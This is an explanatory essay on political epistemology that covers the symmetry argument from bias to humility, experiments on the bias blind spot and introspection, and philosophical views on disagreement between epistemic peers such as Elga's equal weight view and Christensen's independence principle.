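# If bias misleads political opponents, does it mislead oneself? The symmetry argument for humility about political beliefs

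## What does the symmetry argument say?

People often attribute their political opponents' views to bias. According to the symmetry argument, the same biases probably affect their own political views, so they should hold those views with less confidence. The argument belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Philosophers who discuss it draw on experiments about political reasoning and on the theory of disagreement, which concerns what a person should believe on learning that others believe the opposite.

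American disputes over concealed-carry laws show how the problem arises. These laws let adults with no criminal record or history of mental illness carry hidden handguns in public. Whether they reduce violent crime is a factual question. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020), cite a survey in which 47 percent of people on the political right thought most scientists agree that they do, while 47 percent of people on the left thought most scientists disagree. The US National Research Council had concluded in 2004 that the available evidence did not settle the question, so many people on each side thought the research was more conclusive than it was.

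Each side can easily attribute the other's view to bias. A supporter of the laws may think that opponents dismiss any study that favours carrying because they dislike guns and the sort of people who own them. An opponent may think that supporters enjoy their guns and believe whatever lets them keep carrying. In both explanations, people judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion. Such charges are common, and *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that liberals and conservatives accuse each other of partisan bias.

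### Terms

- *Credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that concealed carry reduces crime thinks the claim four times as likely to be true as false.
- *Bias* is a systematic tendency to depart from a standard of good judgment in one direction, as opposed to random error. A reader who looks for flaws only in studies that favour guns is biased, whereas one who misreads tables now one way and now the other is just careless.
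- *Reliability* is the chance that a person's verdict on a given kind of question is correct. Someone who gets nine in ten questions about crime policy right has a reliability of 0.9 on such questions.
- *Anti-reliable* means wrong more often than chance, so that the person's verdict is evidence for the opposite. On a quiz with two options per question a guesser gets about half right; someone who gets one in five right is anti-reliable, and a listener should bet on the options she rejects.
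- *First-order evidence* bears directly on the disputed claim. Crime rates before and after a state changed its gun law are an example.
- *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well one has judged the first-order evidence. A pilot who learns that thin air dulls the mind without any warning sign has higher-order evidence about her own fuel calculation.
- A *symmetry breaker* is a good reason to think that one party to a disagreement is likelier to be right. It would be one if a disputant had read the crime studies and the other had read only headlines.

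Philosophers disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, contrasts two views. Thomas Kelly defends the view that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. On the neutral view, a bias is any assumption, not itself evidence, that steers people toward some conclusions over others. The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is a bias on the neutral view, though usually a helpful one. The symmetry argument works only with the bad kind of bias, because a tendency that everybody shares and that mostly leads to the truth gives nobody a reason for doubt.

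### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A type of bias explains, at least in part, why one's opponents hold their view.
2. That type of bias is common among people in general.
3. One has no good reason to think oneself exempt from it on the question in dispute.
4. So one's own view is less likely to be correct than it seemed.
5. So one should lower one's credence in that view.

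People tend to accept premise 1 already. In a 2005 experiment by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who agreed with it did. One explanation is that people take their own outlook to be objective. As *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* describes this theory, they think anyone who disagrees must be missing something about reality. But that could be information, and a person who attributes an opponent's view to ignorance alone hasn't accepted premise 1.

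Premise 2 is a psychological claim. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and accepted them uncritically, but argued against opposing ones. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports similar results from three more recent experiments, in which people's prior beliefs about the topic affected their evaluations more than the quality of the argument did.

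These ratings don't prove bias by themselves, because someone who already has strong evidence for a claim has some reason to expect a mistake in an argument against it. Mistakes on tests of logic are harder to justify this way, since prior beliefs don't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Carter and McKenna cite a study by Anup Gampa and colleagues in which people on both sides had trouble recognising valid arguments against their own politics and invalid arguments for it.

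Premise 3 is only that one lacks a good reason to think one is unbiased, which is weaker than the claim that one *is* biased. Intelligence and political knowledge may not provide such a reason. Taber and Lodge found that the more politically knowledgeable participants conformed their assessments to their prior beliefs more, perhaps because they had more material with which to find fault. Feeling fair-minded doesn't help much either, because people tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Machuca, in *Disagreement* (2024), adds that people notice their own decisions vary with things that ought not to matter, as when a teacher's grades depend on the time of day, and that irrelevant factors might therefore sway them in disputes with other people too.

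A made-up case shows how the premises lead to step 4. Suppose Ann thinks that concealed carry reduces crime. She also thinks her reliability on such questions is 0.9 when she reasons well but only 0.6 when she reasons toward a conclusion she likes. She can't tell which she did this time and considers the two equally likely, so her expected reliability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If her own verdict is all she has to go on, her credence should also be 0.75, down from 0.9 before she considered bias. The size of the drop depends on how likely the bias is and how much it lowers her reliability, and the numbered argument doesn't specify either.

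Step 5 also assumes that higher-order evidence should affect credence even when the original reasoning was flawless. Even if the pilot's fuel calculation is correct, she should trust it less once she knows about the thin air. Philosophers dispute whether Ann is in the same position.

### Three sources of pressure

Writers on political humility often run together three reasons for lowering confidence, and each depends on different premises.

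Disagreement can be a reason for humility even when nobody is biased. In *Political Beliefs* (2024), Traldi imagines a bus taking eighty passengers to a concert. The driver asks which way to turn, and in every pair of seats one passenger says east and the other says west. A passenger who was sure of "east" now has good reason to wonder. Nobody on the bus has a motive to get the direction wrong, so the case doesn't rely on premises 1 to 3. It does assume that the other passengers are about as likely to be right as oneself, or at least that their answers are some evidence of the right direction.

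Evidence of a shared bias, unlike disagreement, would have the same force if no opponent spoke up. It depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 mostly serves to hold people to what they have already conceded, since anyone who thinks a bias is strong enough to mislead millions of opponents can't call it trivial in their own case. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* (2022), separates this worry from disagreement with an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that Oxford graduates like himself tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Harvard graduates tended to deny. For Joshi, the trouble is that where one studied, and whose approval one needed there, may have shaped the belief, and the disagreement is a clue to that.

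Premise 1 affects these two kinds of pressure in opposite ways. Calling an opponent biased gives a reason to discount her dissent, which eases the pressure from disagreement. But the charge also raises the question of whether one shares the bias, and Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, warns that it can then "explode in our hands".

A third pressure comes from how opinions cluster by party. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), observes that views on abortion, guns and the minimum wage come in bundles, although the issues are orthogonal, meaning that an answer to one doesn't rationally commit anyone to an answer on the others. Someone who thinks her own party is right about the whole bundle has to think the other party is anti-reliable across it, which is hard to explain. This argument depends on the issues really being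 orthogonal. It doesn't start from premises 1 to 3, though a common bias is an obvious possible explanation for the bundles. A voter who sides with each party half the time avoids this pressure but could still be biased on every issue.

### Hypocrisy, equal merit and the middle ground

The symmetry argument differs from a charge of hypocrisy, which is what "you're biased too" usually means in a political quarrel. The charge is that the accuser breaks a rule she applies to others, which has no bearing on whether her view is true. A smoker who warns that smoking causes cancer may be a hypocrite, but she is right. The accuser can also answer the charge by dropping her accusation, but that doesn't answer the symmetry argument. Premises 2 and 3 concern how she came to her own opinion, so she would have to deal with them even if she had never accused anyone of bias.

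The symmetry argument concerns how reliable her judgment is, and it doesn't show that her view is false, either. Carter and McKenna describe two students who both absorb whatever opinions the people around them approve of. Tim grows up in a household that praises sound climate science, and he believes that the planet is warming. His counterpart grows up where people mention climate change only to dismiss it, and believes that the planet isn't warming. Tim is right even though he has the same weakness as his counterpart.

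So both sides can be equally exposed to bias even if one is right and the other wrong. In the survey that includes the concealed-carry figures, 78 percent of people on the left and 19 percent on the right thought most scientists agree that global temperatures are rising, as the expert reports say they are. The expert reports also say that safe methods exist for burying nuclear waste. The right came closer on that question, with 37 percent thinking most scientists agree, compared with 20 percent of the left. Carter and McKenna allow that one side may be further out of step with the experts overall, since the symmetry argument doesn't require the two sides to be equally accurate.

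Lower confidence doesn't have to mean a credence of 0.5. Ann fell from 0.9 to 0.75 and still thinks her view is three times as likely to be true as false. The equal weight view, which gives an equally reliable opponent's opinion as much weight as one's own, doesn't always lead to 0.5 either. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, states it as a rule to move halfway between the two credences, so a person at 0.9 who disagrees with an equally reliable person at 0.3 ends up at 0.6. When a question has more than two possible answers, 0.5 isn't neutral. Concealed carry might lower violent crime, raise it or make no difference, and nobody can coherently give each of those a credence of 0.5.

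Suspending judgment is a stronger response, and philosophers differ over how often disagreement warrants it. Machuca favours it in the disputes he examines. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view but denies that it leads to suspending judgment on everything one's intelligent and well-informed friends disagree about.

A centrist compromise, such as allowing concealed carry only after a training course, is also a policy, and the claim that it would work best needs its own evidence. Centrists explain other people's political beliefs too, often by attributing partisans' views on both sides to team loyalty. They can apply the three premises to themselves, as anyone else can.

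### The main replies

Some critics reject premise 1. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, disputes the standard story that people drift apart politically because they are irrational. Others grant that bias is common but think one political side has more of it, which Ditto and colleagues tested using 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. One reply to the pressure from disagreement is that political opponents are not equals. Traldi credits Elga with the thought that someone who disagrees with us throughout ethics and politics must, in our view, be getting a great deal wrong. According to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly holds that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally better placed to resist doubt, even if her opponent can accuse her of bias in return. Another objection is that if a general human weakness were enough to lower confidence in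 political beliefs, it would seem to threaten beliefs about nearly everything else. The argument may also undermine itself, at least where it relies on the equal weight view. As Weatherson notes, not everyone believes that view, so anyone who does has to become less confident of it.

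## Can people tell whether they are biased by looking inward?

The symmetry argument's third premise is that Ann has no good reason to think herself exempt from bias. She might reply that she has gone back over how she reached her view on concealed carry and found no wishful thinking. Whether this gives her a good reason depends on how well people can detect their own biases by introspection (examining their own thoughts and feelings). Psychologists have studied the question mostly by comparing how much bias people report in themselves with how much they see in others.

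### The blind spot experiments

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

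Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap narrowed, with students rating themselves 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. But this gap is harder to justify, because the members of a class can't on average be less biased than its average member. Seventy-six travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased than the other people there.

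Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people recognise a bias they have just shown. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80 percent of people rate themselves this way, and predicted how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 expected it to rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. The other 60 thought their ratings were accurate or too modest. If at most half of the 91 students, or 46, really were better than average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong.

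In the last experiment, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score judged the test more valid. Those 30 students then rated how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test, and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave their partners an average of 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Most of the gap came from students told they had done well, who saw bias in their partners' complaints about the test. When a second question named the bias instead of describing it, the difference was too small to rule out chance, and 15 pairs are weak evidence either way.

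Political opponents often have a personal stake in their dispute, as gun owners do in debates about carrying guns. In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) asked 68 Jewish, Arab and Muslim participants at campus events on the Middle East conflict whether such a stake illuminates a person's perspective or biases it. Some answered about themselves and others about someone on the opposite side. Each side thought that a personal stake biased its opponents more than itself.

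The same thing happened when 79 Cornell students considered affirmative action. White students thought that ethnicity would cloud a minority student's view of the policy and slightly improve a fellow white student's. Minority students thought the reverse, and more strongly. The two groups can't both be right, but one could be, since people who have experienced discrimination may know things about it that others don't.

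People are also more willing to admit bias in general than in a particular judgment. When Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 99 students about predictions of their own future, such as whether they would live past 80, the students saw the least wishful thinking in predictions they had just made themselves. So someone could accept that bias is common, including in herself, and still never find a political belief of her own that she thinks is biased.

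The gap is well established. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) note that a 2021 series of experiments reproduced the 2002 results, and they also found a gap for each of 18 biases. According to *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, the gap begins in childhood and appears across cultures, including in medicine, law and investing. Psychologists agree less about its causes.

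### Three proposed causes

One explanation is that people judge themselves by introspection and others by behaviour. Most biases operate without awareness, but a person who wonders whether she judged fairly searches her thoughts, finds a sincere wish to be fair, and takes this as evidence that she wasn't biased. She can't search her opponent's thoughts, so she relies on what he does and on general ideas about what sways people. She may reason that he owns guns and likes the conclusion, so he is probably biased. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2006) calls people's excessive trust in their own introspection the *introspection illusion*.

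Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 127 students how they had assessed bias in ratings of personal traits. Students who had assessed their own ratings reported searching more for inner motives and relying less on general theories about bias than students who had assessed someone else's. The experiment on predictions adds evidence that doesn't depend on such reports. The more another student's predictions differed from what people expected a typical student to say, the more bias participants suspected in them (a correlation of 0.45). When participants assessed their own predictions, the correlation was practically zero.

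Knowing what others were thinking does not seem to make people judge them as leniently as they judge themselves. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested this by giving observers access to other people's introspections. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, participants thought aloud and some observers received a record of their thoughts. Those observers saw as much bias as observers without one, even though they considered the reports genuine. Pronin's review likewise reports that the blind spot persisted when people had detailed access to others' introspections.

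So people give little weight to someone else's honest report of feeling unbiased and a lot of weight to their own. Ann would hardly change her mind about an opponent because he had looked inward and found no bias. Unless she has reason to think her introspection is more reliable than his, she shouldn't be very reassured when she finds no bias in herself.

A second explanation is that people take their own outlook to be objective, which psychologists call *naive realism*. If Ann thinks her view of gun laws simply follows from the crime figures, she will first assume that a colleague who disagrees hasn't seen them. If she learns that he has, she will conclude that something is distorting his judgment. If this explanation is right, people should see more bias in others the more they disagree with them. Pronin reports this pattern among US students who, after the attacks of September 11, 2001,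 judged fellow students' views on how to respond to terrorism.

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose a simpler explanation of the blind spot. People believe that they assess the world correctly, and they process information in ways that fit their existing beliefs, including this one. The blind spot would then be an ordinary case of confirmation bias, and it could arise even in someone with no wish to look good.

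The third proposed cause is that people generally want to think well of themselves. In the airport survey, the more undesirable a bias was, the freer of it people claimed to be compared with others. In an experiment reported in *Motivated bias blind spot*, participants showed a smaller blind spot when the description of a bias focused on its good outcomes than when it focused on its bad ones.

Vanity can't explain everything, though. The Stanford students didn't claim to be better than their classmates about procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. These failings are unflattering, but people eventually notice them. People also tend to be least aware of the biases they dislike most, so Pronin and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of dislike and awareness in their surveys.

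### Does intelligence help?

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested whether clever people have smaller blind spots by comparing participants' blind spots with their scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test, and on measures of how reflective and open-minded they were. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary, the study dealt with errors of reasoning, such as judging a decision by its outcome. Participants who scored higher had larger blind spots and were generally no less prone to the errors. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), by contrast, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues found that verbal scores made no difference and that people with higher maths scores had slightly smaller blind spots. But they asked mostly about social biases such as stereotyping, and both teams relied on self-reported test scores.

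Mandel and colleagues measured ability directly in two online experiments with 1,057 American and Canadian adults. More able participants again had larger blind spots, though the correlation was only about 0.20. To check whether able people see less bias in themselves because they have less of it, the researchers gave 404 of the participants tasks that measured six biases. The more able participants showed less of three of them. But people who thought themselves unusually free of a particular bias were no freer of it than anyone else, except for the halo effect, which in this study meant letting someone's good looks improve one's opinion of their other qualities.

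The same experiment gave only weak support to the introspection explanation, a leading account of the blind spot. Even when judging themselves, participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on a search for inner motives, though the gap was smaller than when they judged others. Differences in how much extra weight they gave introspection when judging themselves rather than others accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in blind spots. But these results depend on people's reports of how they reached their ratings, and the explanation itself gives a reason to distrust such reports.

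Mandel and colleagues found more support for a more mundane explanation based on how psychologists ask the question. Participants usually read that people show a particular bias, and then rate the average person. A high rating just repeats what they have read, which leaves open how biased they are themselves. As this explanation predicts, about three quarters of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, and ratings of others varied less than self-ratings.

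This could explain part of the gap in the surveys. But self-ratings might vary more anyway, because people differ and know more about themselves than about an average stranger. The explanation also doesn't fit the studies of personal stakes very well. In those studies, Ehrlinger and colleagues presented insight and bias as alternatives without suggesting that most people are biased, and participants still favoured their own side.

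### Is introspection bound to fail?

Experiments can show at most that human introspection is bad at finding bias. In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly makes the stronger claim that introspection is necessarily unreliable for detecting our own biases, and that "even God could not have made us" highly reliable at detecting them that way.

Kelly views bias as a departure from a genuine norm, and he applies this view to the bias blind spot in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023). It suggests why looking inward may not reveal bias. Whether Ann is too harsh on a study depends on how good the study is, and she can't find that out by examining her feelings. She has to assess the study again, and if she is biased about guns, the same bias will probably affect her second assessment. Kelly also holds that a person's social environment can make her biased even when her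 inner processes work perfectly, in which case she would have no inner fault to find.

Kelly adds that what people think about a topic limits whom they can reasonably call biased about it. Someone who thinks a study is weak will think everyone who calls it weak, including herself, has judged it correctly. So part of the blind spot may come simply from having an opinion, without any special illusion.

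The philosopher Daniel Greco commented on these claims in *Introspecting Bias*. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (December 2025), clarifies his view of introspection and argues that it is consistent with the possibilities Greco raises. Kelly also grants that the credibility of his claims depends in some ways on further empirical research.

Some recent research is more favourable to introspection than the older experiments. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave people a series of tasks that each induced one bias, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Participants then reported whether and how they thought the bias had influenced them. Across tasks, their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

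These results count against the idea that people are always blind to their own biases. They don't refute Kelly, who denies only that introspection could be *highly* reliable, and even a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only a fifth of the variation. The most accurate participants are harder for him to explain, unless they inferred the influence from their answers instead of looking inward. It is also unclear how far the results extend to politics, because a person may have formed a political belief over decades and may find it hard to recall what swayed her early on.

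### How much is a feeling of fairness worth?

Ann's search of her own thoughts gives her some evidence, but probably not much. Before the search, she thought it equally likely that she had reasoned well (reliability 0.9) or with a bias (0.6). Suppose that 90 percent of people who have reasoned well find no sign of bias, and that 80 percent of biased people also find none. These figures are invented, but they fit the idea that most biases escape notice. If Ann finds nothing, the probability that she reasoned well rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53, and her expected reliability rises from 0.75 to 0.76. If only 20 percent of biased people missed the signs, finding nothing would raise her expected reliability to about 0.85.

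Looking inward is more informative when it turns up a sign of bias than when it finds none. Ehrlinger and colleagues mention the person who loses a coin toss, proposes "two out of three", and knows she wouldn't have done so if she had won. If Ann notices a similar pull in herself, the probability that she was biased rises to two thirds on the first set of figures, and her expected reliability falls to 0.70.

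The blind spot experiments mostly measure average differences between ratings, so they don't show that any particular person is as biased as any other. Some of the people who claim to be less biased than others are right. Of the 60 Stanford students who stood by their flattering self-ratings, as many as 46 could have been correct.

The gap can also come from seeing too much bias in other people. Pronin describes experiments in which students wrongly expected self-interest to sway their peers. Payment made no difference to students' plans to give blood, and the effect on their own social life made no difference to their opinion of a campus ban on beer kegs. Someone who makes this mistake about political opponents should withdraw some of her accusations, but she needn't become more suspicious of herself. Pronin leaves open when the blind spot comes mainly from denying one's own bias and when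 mainly from exaggerating other people's.

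## What does disagreement with someone equally reliable require?

Ann learned little about her own bias by looking inward. She might learn more from another person's verdict, because if two people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is wrong. Elga introduces the problem with the factual question of whether the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. Suppose Carla and Dan have read the same crime statistics and sociological reports, and have no other evidence. Carla concludes that the death penalty didn't significantly deter crime, and Dan concludes that it did. Until now, each has thought the other just as good at judging such claims.

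Conciliatory views hold that when two equally reliable people disagree, both must become less confident. Steadfast views allow at least one of them, in some cases, to stay as confident as before. Some philosophers defend positions in between, on which both should become somewhat less confident, but not always by the same amount.

### Two meanings of "peer"

Philosophers would call Carla and Dan *epistemic peers*, but they use the term in two senses. In the standard sense, peers have the same evidence and are equal in qualities such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In Elga's sense, Carla counts Dan as a peer about a claim if she thinks they would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement about it.

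Someone can be a peer in one sense but not the other. Carla may grant that Dan is as clever, well informed and fair-minded as she is, and still think that he would probably be wrong if they disagreed about the death penalty, perhaps because she thinks he is wrong about prisons and policing. Dan is then her peer only in the standard sense. Someone could also be her peer only in Elga's sense, such as a colleague whose better data makes up for poorer judgment.

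How much a rule about peers demands depends on how peers are defined. If peers are equals in evidence and ability, a rule that gives their opinions equal weight covers many political disputes but is easy to doubt. On Elga's definition, the rule is harder to reject because it covers only people who already accept that the other person would be just as likely to be right. It may also cover few political disputes. Elga thinks that people at opposite ends of politics seldom accept this about each other, and gives the example of two friends who disagree about abortion and most of the questions connected with it.

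His definition also depends on what Carla thinks of Dan, whatever Dan is really like. Her evidence about him could be misleading, but it is reasonable for her to rely on it until she learns otherwise.

### The equal weight view in full

In its simple form, the equal weight view is that Carla should think she is no more likely to be right than her peer. In Elga's more general statement, when Carla learns that someone disagrees with her, her probability that she is right should equal her prior conditional probability that she would be right.

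"Prior" means prior to Carla's thinking the question through and finding out what Dan thinks, not necessarily earlier in time. If she made up her mind years before she met Dan, she had no opinion of him then. She has to ask whom she would expect to be right if she set aside her own reasoning about this question. Elga compares this to asking what someone thinks of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, which means asking for the person's present opinion with one source removed.

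"Conditional" means given whatever Carla has since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose she knows that Dan, unlike her, reasons poorly in hot weather, and she would have estimated beforehand that he'd be the mistaken one in 80 percent of their hot-weather disagreements. If they then disagree on a hot day, she should be 80 percent confident that he is wrong. So the view also applies to people she considers better or worse judges than herself, and it requires equal weight only when her prior conditional probability that the other person is mistaken is 50 percent.

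The circumstances can include how much coffee each person has drunk and how sure each felt, but not the reasoning that led Carla to her answer. To estimate her chance of being right given that reasoning, she would have to work through the disputed question again, so the estimate would no longer be prior to her thinking about that question. Without this restriction, the equal weight view would only require her to take account of all her evidence, which hardly anyone disputes.

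Weatherson states the equal weight view as a rule to move halfway between the two credences, a simpler version that critics often attack. Most of the dispute about equal weight doesn't depend on the exact formula for combining credences.

### The horse race

Elga's main argument starts with Carla and a friend watching a race between Horse A and Horse B. Each considers the other an equally good judge of races. Carla becomes confident that A won, and her friend becomes equally confident that B did.

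Suppose Carla could reasonably be 70 percent confident that she got this race right and her friend got it wrong. She would then have some evidence that she judges races better than her friend. Now suppose they disagree about 100 races and never learn any of the results. If Carla is 70 percent confident each time, she should expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. If she also treats the races as independent, she should be practically certain that she has the better record.

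But Carla has only compared her friend's answers with her own. Her friend could do the same and conclude the opposite. Elga considers it absurd that anyone could learn this way that she is the better judge, and the argument works for any figure above 50 percent. He compares it to checking one's colour vision by looking at a series of walls and noting that each is the colour it looks. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*. Even if Carla is the better judge, comparing answers gives her no evidence of it.

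Elga thinks the same reasoning applies when people assess a body of evidence, but critics dispute this. Once the race is over, Carla can rely only on how it looked to her and to her friend, but in the death penalty dispute she still has the statistics. Kelly bases his alternative on this difference in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010).

### The restaurant bill

One objection to the equal weight view is that some answers are too silly to take seriously, even from a peer. Carla and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic divide the bill for a modest dinner. Carla works out that they owe $28 each, and her friend says $280. Carla should surely favour her own answer.

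Elga replies that the equal weight view leads to the same conclusion, because the circumstances of the disagreement include Carla finding her friend's answer absurd. Before doing the sum, she would have thought the two of them equally likely to be right if they disagreed. But she would also have thought that if they disagreed *and* her friend's answer struck her as absurd, she was much more likely to be right. On the equal weight view, she should use the second probability.

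The symmetry returns if Carla's friend finds her answer of $28 just as absurd. Carla then has to ask which of them is probably right when both react this way. If this has happened often, and each has had to concede about half the time, she should think the two answers equally likely. Many political disputes resemble this second version. Someone who finds it ridiculous to deny her view of gun laws usually has opponents who find her view ridiculous too, so her reaction alone doesn't make her more likely to be right.

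Kelly explains a similar case differently. In his version, the friend's answer is $450 a head, which is more than the whole bill. Carla can see the total, and a share can't be larger than that, so her first-order evidence overwhelms the fact that a peer disagrees. Both explanations let Carla dismiss the answer, but they differ over whether she may use the disputed arithmetic to do so.

### Setting one's own reasoning aside

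In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen defends the independence principle: when Carla assesses how much Dan's opinion about a claim should count, she shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion about that claim. He takes the basic difference between conciliatory and steadfast views to be whether they accept this principle.

The principle is meant to stop Carla from arguing, "Dan thinks the death penalty deterred crime. But it didn't, so he is wrong, and I needn't worry that he disagrees." This begs the question because it assumes what Dan denies. Christensen points out that an amateur could use the same argument to dismiss any number of people she took to be experts.

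Carla may still use facts *about* her reasoning, such as how careful it was. Christensen shows this with two versions of a restaurant case. In the first, two friends with equally good records each calculate a share of the bill once, in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Even most opponents of conciliatory views agree that neither friend should be much more confident in one answer than in the other. In the second version, each friend has done the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and has got their own original answer every time. Many people think the friend who got $43 should barely lower their confidence in that answer.

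Critics such as Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa take the second version to refute the independence principle, since the only sign that something is wrong with the friend seems to be her answer. Christensen replies that two sober, sincere people who had both checked so carefully would almost never get different answers, so something odd has probably happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, or drunk, or didn't really check. Each person can rule out more of these possibilities for herself than for her friend, using what Lackey calls *personal information*. This reasoning doesn't rely on the answer of $43, and the friends could have gone through it before they saw the bill. In the first version, the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which neither can rule out for herself.

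Political bias is much more like the ordinary slip than the practical joke. It is common, and the blind spot experiments suggest that people often don't notice it in themselves. Machuca argues more generally that personal information can rarely break the symmetry in real disputes, because people know too little about their opponents' reasoning and are often mistaken about their own.

The principle has other critics. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) adapts an example from Kelly in which an editor called Rory has just read an article about the Black Death. A colleague, whom she normally considers her peer on well-known history, tells her that the Black Death never happened. It seems that she could simply answer that it did happen, so he is wrong. Christensen would look for other explanations of the colleague's claim, such as a joke or a lost bet. But *From Independence to Conciliationism*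 (Lord 2014) argues that finding some permissible way to reach the right verdict isn't enough, because the principle still forbids a more direct way that is legitimate.

Justin defends a narrower principle, on which Rory has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Here, that is the common history that she and her colleague both know, so she may still rely on the article. This defence is rather fragile, and Justin admits that it has a problem if the colleague has read the article too. Without the article, Rory would hardly have been unsure about the Black Death.

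*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (Moon 2016) offers another kind of counterexample. As Justin retells it, a trustworthy source tells Rory that David is at a party and that Peter is unreliable about where David is. When Peter says that David stayed home, Rory may dismiss him, even though her reason comes from the same statement that convinced her David was at the party. Moon therefore revises the principle.

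So the exact wording is unsettled. But the counterexamples depend on overwhelming evidence or on specific information about the other person's reliability, and Carla has neither in her dispute with Dan. As Christensen notes about cases of extreme confidence, people almost never disagree about such things, so these cases tell us little about controversial questions.

### Trusting one's own judgment more

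The simplest alternative to equal weight is the *extra weight view*, on which Carla should give her own opinion more weight than a peer's because it is hers, and so move toward Dan, but less than halfway. The horse-race argument is most effective against this view, as Kelly agrees with Elga. If both friends may favour themselves in every dispute, even the worse judge can treat a long series of his own mistakes as evidence that he is the better one.

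Enoch (2010), in *Not just a truthometer*, gives a subtler argument from the first-person standpoint. A "truthometer" would be a device with a certain probability of giving true readings, and Enoch denies that people can treat themselves as nothing more than that. When Carla thinks about the death penalty, she has to start from her own beliefs. From where she stands, she is comparing the fact that the death penalty didn't deter crime with Dan's belief that it did, rather than comparing two people's opinions. So she may count the disagreement as evidence that Dan is less reliable. As Justin explains the position, she should become less confident in her claim and think both of them less reliable, but she may lower her estimate of Dan's reliability more than her own. How far she should go depends on what else she justifiably believes.

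This seems to allow bootstrapping, and Enoch accepts that it does. He thinks the alternative is worse, because if people could trust their own abilities only as far as their track record supports, they would soon have to be sceptics about almost everything.

One of Justin's two replies is that Enoch counts the disagreement twice. To become less confident in her claim, Carla has to treat the disagreement as evidence of her own mistake, and to judge Dan less reliable, she has to treat it as evidence of his. This reply seems too quick, because Carla can be unsure whose mistake it was, just as a detective with two suspects can reasonably become more suspicious of both because of a single clue. But she also needs a reason to suspect Dan *more* than herself, and if her only reason is that he disagrees with her, she has the same problem as in the horse race example.

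The other reply is that people can trust themselves in general and still give way when a peer disagrees. Justin imagines two equally good copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same texts. In 80 percent of cases they agree and are right, in 10 percent they agree and are wrong, and in the other 10 percent they disagree, and each is right in half of those cases. Before she hears from her colleague, each editor can expect to be right in 85 percent of cases. Once she learns that they disagree, her chance of being right falls to 50 percent. This calculation doesn't lead to general scepticism, and she has used only her own beliefs, including those about how often she and her colleague make mistakes. So even if Enoch is right that people have to start from their own beliefs, it doesn't follow that they may favour themselves.

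### Does it matter who judged the evidence correctly?

On the *right-reasons view*, which Kelly defended in 2005, the person who judged the evidence correctly may keep her view and the other person should change his. Suppose the statistics support a credence of 0.2 that the death penalty deterred crime, and Carla has a credence of 0.2 while Dan has 0.8. Carla may keep her credence, because Dan's mistake doesn't change the statistics. Dan may not keep his, however sure he feels, so the right-reasons view avoids the main problem with the extra weight view.

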